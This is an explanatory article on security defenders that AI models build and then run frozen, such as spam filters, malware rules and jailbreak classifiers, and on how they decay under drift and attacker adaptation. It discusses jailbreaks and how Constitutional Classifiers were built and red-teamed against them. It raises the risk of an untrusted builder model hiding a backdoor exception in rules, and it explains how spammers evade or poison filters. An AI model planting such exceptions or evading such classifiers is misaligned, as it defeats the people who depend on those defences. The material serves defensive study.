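# Frozen defences built by AI, attackers who adapt, and the cost of rebuilding

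## What is a frozen generated defender?

A frozen generated defender is security software that a general AI model produces and that then runs without the model. The general model, called the builder model, can do many kinds of work, like the large language models behind chat assistants. It builds the defender offline, before release. The defender has one narrow job, such as separating spam from ordinary email or detecting malicious programs, and follows a fixed procedure until its owner installs a new version.

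Suppose an email provider's engineers give the builder model old messages labelled as spam or harmless and ask it for a filter. They test the filter on other labelled messages that the builder model was not given, study the mistakes and ask for corrections. When the error rates are low enough, they install the filter on the mail servers, where it sorts incoming mail on its own. A spammer can send messages and see which ones arrive, but the messages don't change the filter, and the spammer has no access to the builder model.

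The filter also learns nothing from a message that gets through. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the separation of skill from learning with a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. Drexler observed that this separation is standard practice in software, because each released version can be fixed. It does little harm to a translation program, since languages change slowly and nobody is trying to get a sentence mistranslated. It is a bigger problem for a spam filter, because spammers learn which messages get through.

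### Classifiers, rules and verified code

The builder model can produce several kinds of defender. One is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. For example, a spam filter adds up evidence from a message's words, links and sender, and moves the message to the spam folder if the total is high enough.

A rule set consists of explicit conditions. For example, a bank might block a card after purchases in two distant cities within the same hour, and a clerk can read that rule and explain it to the customer. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, shows how a general model can write such rules. The researchers started from behaviour reports, which record what a program did when it ran in an isolated test environment. They asked Gemini, Google's general model, to name the behaviours that distinguish malicious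 programs from harmless ones and to write one detection rule for each. They then checked the rules against labelled data and kept the good ones. The number of rules a program matches serves as a measure of confidence that it is malicious.

Verified code comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. For example, if the software that opens pictures on a phone is carelessly written, an attacker can send a malformed picture that makes it overwrite its own memory and run the attacker's instructions. A verified version comes with a proof that no picture can do this, so it doesn't need to detect which pictures are hostile. Drexler pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs of this kind, as evidence that practical systems can already offer guarantees that are "mathematically provable, hence unhackable". "Unhackable" is too strong,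 because a proof covers only what the specification mentions.

### Why the general model stays out of operation

The plainest reason to build a filter instead of having a general model judge every message is cost. Suppose the provider handles 100 million messages between one release and the next. With runtime use, in which a general model judges the live cases itself, the provider would call the model 100 million times. A filter that costs $10,000 to build adds a hundredth of a cent per message, and its running cost is tiny. Drexler made the general point that developers can put far more information, computation and time into building a service than the service needs for a typical task. The saving shrinks when the provider has to rebuild often, because fewer messages share the cost of each build.

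The narrow product is also faster on a single case. A mail server or a card terminal has to answer at once, and a small classifier or a list of rules needs little computation. But the advantage can reverse when the attack changes. A general model in live use might recognise a new trick on its first appearance, while a frozen filter that misses it will go on missing it until the next release. Drexler wrote that in markets and on battlefields, gains in reaction time and decision quality can pressure people to hand tactical control to AI systems despite the risks. Blocking attacks as they arrive looks much more like tactical control than like strategic decisions, where he thought the pressure was weak because people have time to weigh advice.

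A fixed product is also easier to examine. The version that engineers test before release is the same one that will run, and an analyst who dislikes one of the rules in *Trident* can delete it. People can read rules, and a program can check a proof, but a neural network classifier is a large table of numbers, and engineers can measure what it does without being able to say why. Drexler conceded that the products of deep learning are mostly opaque in this sense, and he based his argument on knowing what goes into a system and what task it performs.

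The remaining reason is trust. A spam filter can do little more than misplace mail, but a general model with authority over live mail, accounts or networks can do serious damage if it makes a mistake, if its aims differ from its owner's, or if an attacker hides instructions in a message it reads.

### Drexler's argument for narrow products

The argument from trust draws heavily on Drexler, who was responding to a picture of advanced AI familiar from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a single agent that improves itself, acquires general abilities and acts in the world on its own goals. Drexler replied that AI development is an activity that creates products, and that these products need not contain the system that developed them. A translation service, for example, doesn't need the systems used for AI research. People could therefore benefit from very capable development systems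 through stable, task-specific services, which they can test at length before release.

He added that strong optimisation, which many writers feared, can make a product safer by making it narrower. A car optimised for racing, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that a task does not require take up memory and computation, so a development process that penalises the use of those resources will remove the unneeded abilities. This holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the process penalises both resource use and side effects. Filtering email easily meets the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how engineers design the development process.

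Drexler then considered a harder case, in which nobody trusts the capable system. He argued that people could benefit from such a system without setting it to work in the world, because a product need not inherit everything its producer contains. Most discussions had assumed otherwise. Developers could return to saved copies of earlier, harmless versions, repeat the development with variations, and make diverse systems compete to produce the shortest program that still passes a set of demonstration tasks. A heavy penalty on the program's length in bits would leave little room for knowledge or plans that the tasks do not require.

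Drexler had in mind a compact learning system that developers could later train for many purposes. A spam filter is a much more modest product, so in that respect his argument carries over easily. But security adds a difficulty, because a dangerous flaw can be very small. An untrusted builder model could add one exception to a long list of rules so that messages containing a certain odd phrase always pass. The exception would be only a few characters long, and tests on ordinary mail would probably miss it. His other safeguard, having independent systems check and attack one another's work, seems better suited to this danger than pressure for compactness.

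Drexler's case on these points rests on reasoning and engineering analogy, not experiments, and it drew doubts from the start. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author had discussed the model with him several times, called the ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of the conclusions. For defenders, the choice of examples matters most, because a race car does not face an opponent who can quickly rebuild the road to defeat it. Where Drexler did discuss opponents, he relied on teams of attackers and defenders searching for weaknesses before deployment, with ample resources on the defending side. He also listed monitoring, feedback from use and upgrades among the tasks of development. A narrow product in his scheme is stable between versions, and he expected new versions to follow.

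### Drift and adaptation

A frozen filter loses accuracy for two reasons. One is concept drift, a change over time in the data a defender handles, which lowers its accuracy even if nobody is targeting it. For example, fake discount offers multiply before Christmas and fake tax refunds in spring, but a filter built from summer mail is based on few examples of either. Scammers would send the tax messages in spring whatever filter the provider used.

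*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) defines drift statistically. Machine learning assumes that the data a system learns from and the data it later handles come from the same probability distribution. If x is the content of a message and y is its true label, drift means that their joint probability, P(x, y), differs between training and use. The mix of content, P(x), may change, as when tax messages become common. The probability that the same content has a given label, P(y | x), may also change. For example, missed-parcel notices may once have come mainly from couriers but now come mainly from fraudsters. Drift can be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, as with seasonal spam.

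Adversarial adaptation is deliberate change by an attacker in response to what a particular defender blocks. For example, a spammer opens an account with the email provider and sends it an advertisement, which lands in the spam folder. The spammer replaces a telling word with a synonym, misspells another and keeps trying until a version reaches the inbox, then sends that version to a million addresses. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) explains that attackers can often test their work on the current classifier, so what they produce next depends on which classifier is in service. A different filter would have led the spammer to a different wording, but it would not have changed the spring tax message.

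*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) includes this dependence in its definition of adversarial drift, which has three criteria. Only the malicious cases change. The change depends on the deployed classifier, which the attacker gathers information about before trying to evade it. The attacker makes the change to defeat that classifier, so it counts only if performance drops. The tax messages meet the first criterion but not the other two.

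*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) is an early treatment of the problem. Baqazi's course slides on the paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, define adversarial drift as changes that an attacker designs either to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. They define population drift as any change over time in the probability of meeting a given case. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes attacks on a deployed model from poisoning, which attacks the learning process. The spammer with a test account could also use poisoning to make later evasion easier, by sending thousands of harmless messages containing a favourite phrase in the hope that the provider will train the next filter on them. Freezing the filter blocks this route between releases, because nothing the spammer sends changes the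 filter in service, but each rebuild from recent mail reopens it.

Writers on malware often use "concept drift" for both untargeted change and evasion. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, studied drift in programs that they describe as evolving by design to defeat detection. The 2026 definition above also counts obfuscation, or disguising a program's code, as a source of drift. A published figure for concept drift may therefore combine the two, and the usual test makes them hard to separate. Researchers build a detector from older samples and run it on newer ones. According to Baqazi, Kantchelian and colleagues split a malware collection at a date in mid-April and concluded that evaluations should keep samples in the order they appeared instead of shuffling them. That is sound advice for measuring drift, but the newer samples already existed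 when the test began. Their makers may have adapted them to other defenders, but could not have adapted them to the one under test. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift (2026)*, a study of Android malware detectors, notes that researchers have studied drift and resistance to attack extensively but separately, and still understand little about how the two interact.

### The basic measures

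Recall is the share of real attacks that a defender catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive, of which 1,000 are spam. A filter that stops 900 of the spam messages has a recall of 90%. If it also stops 90 of the 9,000 harmless messages, its false positive rate is 1%. Both numbers are needed, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Even a low false positive rate can be a nuisance. In this example, one in eleven messages in the spam folder is harmless, and the proportion grows when attacks are rarer.

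Drift can worsen both recall and the false positive rate, because legitimate mail changes too. For example, a new style of newsletter may resemble last year's spam. A spammer who rewrites messages changes only the spam, so at first recall falls while the false positive rate stays the same. This pattern suggests adaptation but doesn't prove it, because a seasonal change in spam alone would produce the same pattern.

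Evasion time, E, is how long an attacker needs to get past a newly released defender. Response time, R, is how long the defender's side needs to notice an evasion and release a replacement. If a filter enters service on the first of the month and on the third a spammer finds wording that gets past it, E is two days. If the provider notices on the sixth and installs a new filter on the tenth, R is seven days. The work from noticing to installation is called the regeneration cycle, and here it takes four days. E for the new filter is measured from the tenth.

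It can take a long time to notice that attackers have adapted. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* warns that most methods for detecting drift treat it as independent of the deployed classifier, which lets attackers manipulate the detection. A spammer who sends the successful wording in small batches may keep complaints below the level that raises an alarm.

The refresh interval, T, is the time between one scheduled release and the next. A provider can replace its filter on a fixed schedule, or monitor the filter and rebuild it when performance falls. Many could do both. With a 30-day schedule and no emergency releases, the spammer who succeeds on the third can keep getting spam through for 28 days, compared with seven if the provider responds as described. The formulas for choosing T weigh that exposure against the cost of each release.

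## How does a general model build a defender it does not run?

Every release, scheduled or not, starts with a build, in which the builder model writes a draft, a separate check finds faults in it, and the model tries again. The check is different for rules, classifiers and verified code, and it determines how much the owner knows about a defender when it enters service.

### From a threat report to a rule

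Security companies publish reports on the break-ins they investigate. A report may spend dozens of pages on how a group entered a network, which programs it ran and which internet addresses it used. Monitoring software can't use this until somebody turns it into rules, which is slow, skilled work. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that public rules existed for only 60 of 193 known attack patterns. The paper's system, AutoSigma, uses language models to turn reports into rules in Sigma, a common format that organisations can convert into search queries for whichever log-monitoring product they own.

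AutoSigma first picks out the attackers, software flaws and tools that a report names, and matches the behaviour to a public catalogue of attack techniques. It then looks up what the report leaves out. For example, one report describes how the hacking group APT41 exploited a flaw in Citrix networking equipment. The report gives the flaw's reference number, so AutoSigma can fetch a description, a severity rating and the affected versions from a public database. Next, a model splits the account into single steps, each of which gets its own rule, because one rule can't capture a whole break-in. The steps in the Citrix case are finding a vulnerable device, exploiting the flaw and downloading a malicious file.

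To write a rule, AutoSigma searches a public collection of more than 3,600 Sigma rules for the ones closest in meaning and uses them as templates. One model drafts the new rule. A second model scores the draft for correctness, completeness and format, and lists what needs fixing. A draft that scores below 8 out of 10 goes back for revision, up to five times. Model charges come to less than a cent per report. The process is too slow for live use, but it only has to run once for each report.

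The second model improves the form of the rules. On five reports about APT41, it raised the share of rules that converted into a query without error from about 87% to 100% in the version using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With a much smaller model run on the researchers' own hardware, the share rose from 50% to 76%. These models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

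But a rule that converts without error may still search for the wrong thing. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues define a valid rule as one that converts and also detects at least one relevant malicious event, yet the test they describe only checks conversion. They report no false positive rate on harmless logs. The second model can object that a condition looks too broad, but it only reads the rule and doesn't run it on any data. This matters because AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules per report on 20 reports about attacks on cloud services, and 12 of the 21 had no counterpart among the rules people had written for the same reports. The researchers count these as discoveries. Some may be, but others could flood an analyst with false alarms.

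The rules also included 96% of the internet addresses and similar traces in the APT41 reports, compared with 18% for rules that ChatGPT wrote without AutoSigma's extra steps. But an attacker can easily change an address, and the researchers note that such traces don't stay useful for long. They also assume that the reports are authentic. An attacker who could circulate a false report might influence the next set of rules, much as the spammer with a test account could influence the next filter.

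### From one malicious email to a rule

AutoSigma writes rules and checks their syntax. A fuller process would also test each rule against known attacks and harmless data, then discard or repair the bad ones. *Trident* filtered its malware rules this way, and Sublime Security, an email security company, does something similar with its Autonomous Detection Engineer (ADÉ).

ADÉ starts from a single malicious email. It examines the text, links, attachments and sender, searches Sublime's existing rules for similar attacks, and writes a candidate rule in the company's query language. A syntax checker rejects malformed rules. ADÉ then checks that the rule catches the original email and runs it on past mail to see what else it flags. Specialised helper models assess how many of the flagged messages were malicious, how many were harmless and how easily an attacker might get around the rule. ADÉ revises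 the rule until the results are acceptable, then a human reviewer decides whether to approve it.

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, tested whether this produces good rules or, as some experienced engineers fear, "plausible sounding nonsense". All seven authors work for Sublime, whose product they were assessing. They removed rules written by Sublime's experts from ADÉ's knowledge base one at a time. Each time, they gave ADÉ one email that the missing rule would have caught and asked for a new rule. They then ran the original and new rules on about 45,000 messages from a 14-day period, with the relevant messages labelled by hand. They list 18 held-out rules but give results for 11.

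Their first measure was accuracy, which they scored as follows:

Score = ½ × (TP / (TP + FP) + unique TP / (TP + FP))

TP is the number of malicious emails that the rule flagged, and FP is the number of harmless emails it flagged. Unique TP counts the malicious emails that no other Sublime rule caught. The first fraction is the rule's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The second is higher when the rule catches more emails that the others miss. The table gives four of the eleven results and the totals for all eleven. An email caught by two rules counts twice in the totals.

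| Attack | Malicious emails caught (human / ADÉ) | False alarms (human / ADÉ) | Score (human / ADÉ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 35 | 1 / 0 | 0.754 / 0.557 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 6 | 40 / 0 | 0.826 / 0.917 |
| Script hidden in an attached picture | 276 / 239 | 0 / 0 | 0.996 / 0.998 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 33 / 116 | 2 / 16 | 0.914 / 0.723 |
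| All eleven rules | 3,345 / 740 | 66 / 16 | |

ADÉ's rules caught less than a quarter as many malicious emails as the human rules. They also raised fewer false alarms, but mainly because they flagged less mail. About 98% of alarms were correct for both sets of rules. On the combined score, ADÉ won five comparisons, lost five and tied one, which makes it look closer to the human experts than it was. Its voicemail rule, for example, scored higher than the human one despite catching 6 emails instead of 304, because the formula doesn't penalise a rule for the attacks it misses. Bertiger and colleagues explain that nobody knows how many attacks a rule should have caught. They add that the comparison is uneven, since ADÉ was given one email and the experts had a large collection to work from.

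The second measure was cost. Model charges ranged from $1.51 to $5.13 per rule, averaged about $2.55, and rose with the number of attempts ADÉ needed to get the syntax right. These figures exclude the reviewer's time and the labelling of the mail.

The third measure was robustness, meaning how hard a rule is to evade. The researchers assumed that exact matches on addresses, domains or file fingerprints make a rule brittle, because an attacker can change those details with little effort. They rewarded rules that look at behaviour, such as whether the sender is new to the organisation, or that allow approximate matches. If r is the total of the rewards and p the total of the penalties, the brittleness score is:

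B = 100 / (1 + e^(k(r/p − c)))

Here k and c are constants, and a higher score means a more brittle rule. The averages were almost the same, at 69.1 for ADÉ and 68.8 for the human rules.

This score comes entirely from inspecting the rule. Nobody rewrote an email to see whether it would get through, and Bertiger and colleagues leave tests with altered attacks to future work. ADÉ also receives feedback on brittleness while it writes rules, so it may have learned to use the features that earn rewards. The near tie therefore shows that the two sets of rules use similar features, but not how long either would remain effective.

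### From a list of permitted content to a classifier

A classifier has to learn from labelled examples, and the builder model can write those too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this method against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a chat model gives an answer it has been trained to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender that stops Claude from giving out information about chemical weapons.

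They began with a written list of forbidden and permitted content, which they call a constitution. Forbidden content includes how to acquire, produce and disperse the most tightly controlled chemicals. Permitted content includes school chemistry, common medicines and gardening advice. It also includes some plainly harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to screen only for dangerous chemistry.

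A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then wrote questions on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They also added ordinary harmless text. For an earlier version, they had a model invent new attacks too. They left these out of the chemical weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data less reliable.

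From this material they trained two classifiers. One reads the user's question. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it midway. After each token, a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability p that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training compares every one of these estimates with the correct label for the whole answer:

Loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in p)

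The first term helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language, and λ sets that term's weight. In use, the system cuts off the answer as soon as p passes a threshold, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone was unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token. The researchers therefore started with the separate estimates and gradually shifted to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

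Last, they tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false alarms. A classifier that scores harmless chemistry as possibly harmful needs a lenient threshold to stay within those limits, which lets more attacks through. Examples from the permitted side of the list are valuable for this reason, and adding them improved detection by over 40%.

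The list also makes rebuilding easier. When the researchers noticed a weakness during development, they could change the list and generate new examples without collecting data by hand. An email provider could similarly add a description of a new scam and generate examples of it.

The finished classifiers are much larger than a typical spam filter. Each is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small general model, with further training for this one task, and together they add 23.7% to the computing cost of the model they protect. They are frozen and run without the model that wrote the examples, but it isn't obvious that they have shed the abilities they don't need, as Drexler hoped a narrow product would. When the researchers instead had a larger general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the same cases directly at runtime, it missed more jailbreaks, blocked more ordinary conversations and cost more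 than the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's later system as a more efficient defence. That system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

### From a specification to a proof

Building verified code starts with the specification. For software that opens pictures on a phone, an engineer might specify that the program writes only to the memory set aside for the picture, whatever file arrives. The specification should also require the program to display genuine pictures correctly, because a program that rejected every file would meet the first condition.

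The builder model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The proof consists of small logical steps, and a separate tool called a proof checker examines each one. If a step doesn't follow, the checker reports which one, and the model corrects the program or the proof. The engineer releases the program only when the checker accepts the whole proof.

This check is stronger than a trial on sample data because it covers every possible file, including ones that no attacker has made yet. It also reduces the need to trust the builder model, because no valid proof could exist if a secret exception in the picture software violated the specification. People still have to write the specification correctly.

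### What tests before release can show

For rules and classifiers, tests before release can show whether the defender runs properly and how many mistakes it makes on data the owner already has. The false alarm rate depends on whose data is used. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations with Claude. On two sets of harmless chemistry exam questions, the classifiers blocked 1.5% of the easier set and 26% of the harder one, so a research chemist might find the same product far more annoying than most users do. People had submitted the 45,000 emails in the ADÉ test to Sublime for analysis, so those emails probably differ from the mail in an ordinary inbox.

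Tests can also include attacks that were not in the defender's training data. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from their training examples, including some designed to get past systems with classifiers. The model refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. This is good evidence that the classifiers generalised beyond the techniques they were trained on. But the set of attempts was fixed, and nobody had adjusted the attacks after observing how these particular classifiers responded.

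The researchers ran into this limit when they improved an earlier classifier. They replayed a sample of the attacks people had devised against the old version, and the new version stopped more of them. They cautioned that the result might not be representative, because the attackers had not targeted the new version.

ADÉ's rule for scripts hidden in attached pictures caught 239 malicious emails with no false alarms. Among other conditions, the version Bertiger and colleagues published requires the attachment to contain the recipient's email address. An attacker who knew this could leave the address out, and the rule would miss every message. Its test results would still look just as good, because the old emails contain the address.

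An owner can learn more by paying people to attack the defender before release. Anthropic did this with a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. If a paid attacker gets through in ten hours, the owner knows that evasion time, E, can be as short as ten hours. If nobody gets through, the owner learns less, because real attackers may have more time and stronger reasons to keep trying.

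## How fast does a frozen defender decay when nobody is targeting it?

A defender that passes every test before release can still lose accuracy within months, because new kinds of cases keep appearing even if nobody has studied the defender. Most of the evidence on how fast this happens comes from malware detection, where researchers have large collections of programs dated by when each first appeared.

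*Trident*, from the University of California, Berkeley, is the closest test of a frozen generated defender. Gemini 3 Pro wrote detection rules from one month of malware, and the researchers then ran the rules on malware from the following twelve months.

### How Trident builds its rules

The programs came from a public collection of Windows software, which Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues describe in *BODMAS* (2021). From the end of August 2019 to September 2020, they drew malware at random each month from a security company's database. The collection contains 77,142 harmless programs and 57,293 malicious ones from 581 families, or groups of related programs.

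The Berkeley researchers obtained behaviour reports for 50,090 of the malicious programs and 40,803 of the harmless ones. They built the system from programs that appeared by the end of September 2019 and tested it on those from October 2019 to September 2020.

Gemini read the reports on the 4,307 malicious programs in the first group and wrote 13,998 rules, about three for each program. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that ran without syntax errors, matched the program they came from, matched no harmless program in the validation data, produced errors on fewer than 10% of files, and finished within five minutes.

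The condition about harmless programs corrects a weakness in Gemini's judgement. When the researchers asked Gemini to classify 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs directly, it caught 96.2% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. It flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule, the rule failed the test because it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

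Many of the surviving rules described the same behaviour, because Gemini had written rules for each malicious program separately, so the researchers grouped rules with similar names. This produced 704 groups. Another 1,692 rules resembled no others, and the researchers treated each as its own group. To judge a file, they counted the groups it matched rather than the individual rules.

### Results over twelve months

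*Trident* reports most results as F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The spam filter that caught 900 of 1,000 spam messages and also flagged 90 harmless ones has a recall of 0.9, a precision of about 0.91 and an F1 of about 0.90. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a filter that never raised a false alarm but caught only 100 of the 1,000 spam messages would have an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55.

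For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional classifier on the same first month. It combines many small decision trees and uses static features, which software can read from a file without running it. These include the file's size, the functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. The researchers tested one frozen copy and one that they retrained every month. The table gives averages over the twelve test months.

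| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Does Gemini judge live files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 | No |
| Rules, with Gemini judging uncertain files | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 | Yes |
| Static classifier, frozen | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 | No |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 | No |
| Trident (classifier, rules and Gemini) | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 | Yes |

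The frozen classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident started and finished at 0.975. For the first eight months the classifier scored one or two percentage points higher than the Gemini-assisted rules, and then its recall dropped sharply. An owner who checked it after six months would have had little reason to expect the drop.

Some of the malware the classifier missed came from families that had not existed when the researchers trained it. In September 2020, the last month, it missed 27% of programs from new families, compared with 17% for the rules with Gemini's help. The classifier also became worse at recognising new versions of familiar malware. It missed fewer than 5% of programs from familiar families in each of the first nine months, then 11%, 14% and 15% in the last three. The rules with Gemini's help missed between 3% and 7% throughout.

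*Trident* attributes the stability of its rules to their better performance on new families. Its monthly figures suggest that familiar families mattered more by the end. In September 2020, they accounted for 85% of the malware, about three-quarters of the programs the classifier missed, and most of the gap between the classifier and the rules. A defender can therefore decay considerably even if few new families appear.

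For the monthly retraining, the researchers added a random 1% of the previous month's files with their correct labels, typically fewer than a hundred. This raised the classifier's average F1 from 0.966 to 0.978. Owners may not need a fixed schedule, since Mishra and Stamp (2025) found in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* that retraining only when drift appeared generally came within 1% of the accuracy of periodic retraining.

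### Which results belong to the frozen rules

Trident's steady score doesn't measure how a frozen defender performs, because Gemini still classifies some live files. The system takes a majority vote among the classifier, the rules and Gemini. The rules vote "malicious" if a file matches more than six groups, "harmless" if it matches none, and "uncertain" otherwise. To save money, the system uses Gemini only when the classifier and the rules disagree. If the rules vote "uncertain" and the other two disagree, the classifier's score decides, and it must be higher to label a file malicious when Gemini has labelled it harmless. Only 1.2% of decisions reach this step.

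The frozen rules had a recall of 94.2% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. Recall stayed at about 94%, which is good evidence that rules about behaviour can last a year without an update. The false positive rate is a bigger problem. The monthly rate never went above 3.5%, but even the average is 16 times the frozen classifier's rate.

This difference is hard to see in the F1 scores because more than half of the test files were malicious, whereas most files on a real computer are harmless. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates in the table, the rules would catch 94 of the malicious files and raise about 1,600 false alarms. The frozen classifier would catch about the same number with 100 false alarms, and Trident would catch 96 with about 30.

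Gemini reduced the false alarms by reviewing files that matched only a few groups of rules. Among harmless files, 439 matched one group, 59 matched two and only 3 matched six. When the researchers sent every file that matched between one and six groups to Gemini, the false positive rate fell to 0.24%. Gemini only had to judge just under a tenth of the test files, but the defence still needed it at runtime.

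An owner who wanted to avoid using Gemini at runtime could require at least two matching groups before raising an alarm. Judging by the published counts, this would have cut the false positive rate to about 0.3% and recall to about 91%. The owner could also combine the frozen rules with the frozen classifier. None of the five detectors in the table does this, so the table doesn't show how much of Trident's advantage comes from Gemini and how much from having two different kinds of frozen detector.

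### Why behaviour changes more slowly than files

A malicious program's static features can change even when its behaviour stays the same, which gives the classifier unfamiliar input. A routine update may alter the file's size, imported functions and byte patterns. Malware authors can also add code that does nothing, or pack the program by compressing or encrypting it so that its contents look different.

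Malware's behaviour is harder to change because the malware needs it to do its job. For example, malware meant to survive a restart must get the computer to start it again, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. Finding a new one takes more work than adding useless code. Different families also share many methods, so a rule based on one family's behaviour may catch another.

The malware family fynloski, for example, first appeared in the collection in January 2020, four months after the training data ended. The classifier scored one fynloski program 0.36 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious) and let it through. But several rules caught it because it behaved like programs from three older families that Gemini had seen.

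Rules about behaviour have a different weakness. Some malware does nothing suspicious when it detects that it is in an isolated test environment, and other programs crash before they do anything. Both leave short reports with little for a rule to match, and most of the malware that the rules missed had reports like this. The two methods work well together because the classifier reads the file itself and isn't affected by these failures.

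### What the Trident test leaves open

Nobody was trying to evade Trident's rules, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and Gemini wrote the rules years later. The year of stable recall therefore shows how well the rules work under drift, but not how long they would last once attackers began to study them.

Malware developers may still have adapted to other defenders. *Trident* cites earlier research on developers who upload early versions to public scanning services and keep changing the code until no antivirus product detects it. If those products relied more on files than on behaviour, developers had more reason to change the files than the behaviour, and the comparison may make rules about behaviour look better than they are.

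Gemini may also have benefited from hindsight, because its training data extends several years beyond the malware in the test. The researchers told it to judge only from each behaviour report, gave it no web access, and found no sign in several dozen of its answers that it had memorised the labels of particular files. But its training data may still have indicated which methods remained popular in 2020, and this would help it write durable rules from the malware of 2019. An analyst writing rules in September 2019 would not have had that information.

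The researchers later repeated the exercise with samples from 2026 and obtained a recall of 93.9%, which makes it less likely that the original result depended on memorised data. However, the retest does not measure decay, because there was no gap in time between the samples they used to write the rules and the samples they used to test them.

### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Some software stays in use for much longer than twelve months. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested frozen detectors over a much longer period, using a collection of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. About 37% of the apps are malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products had flagged it and as harmless if none had, and they left out apps flagged by one to three.

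They described each app with 4,561 static features, such as the permissions it requests, the sensitive phone functions it uses and the internet addresses in its code. They trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, leaving out the last month of each year. Two of the detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost, use decision trees. The third, a multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network, and the fourth, a linear support vector machine, adds up a weight for each feature.

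The researchers tested the frozen detectors on apps from the two months they had held back, from a near period (2016 and 2017), and from a far period (2018 to 2025).

| Detector | F1, held-back months | F1, near period | F1, far period | Recall in the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 98%, 49%, 36% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 98%, 48%, 36% |
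| Linear support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 95%, 44%, 30% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 98%, 46%, 32% |

All four detectors missed about half of the malware in the near period and roughly two-thirds in the far period. False alarms changed much less. In the near period they rose for two detectors. The multilayer perceptron's rate went from 2.6% to 4.0% of harmless apps, and the linear support vector machine's from 4.1% to 4.7%. In the far period all four detectors raised fewer false alarms than in the held-back months. LightGBM's rate, for example, fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. This pattern is awkward for a detector's owner, because users complain about false alarms more readily than about malware they haven't noticed.

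Yearly scores varied widely around these averages. The spread of LightGBM's results in the near period implies an F1 of roughly 0.88 in 2016 and 0.31 in 2017. Scores recovered between 2019 and 2022, then fell sharply from 2023 to 2024. A detector's score in one year was therefore a poor guide to its score in the next, and an old detector's score could rise for a while if attackers returned to methods it was trained to detect.

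Part of the fall in F1 after 2023 comes from the shrinking share of malware in the collection. It contains 46,355 malicious apps for 2020 but only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025, compared with more than 44,000 harmless apps in each of the last two years. A detector that caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 446 false alarms and have an F1 of about 0.09. Recall doesn't depend on the proportion of malware, so it is the better measure of decay here. But a recall figure based on 23 apps is very uncertain, and the far-period averages give 2025 as much weight as any other year.

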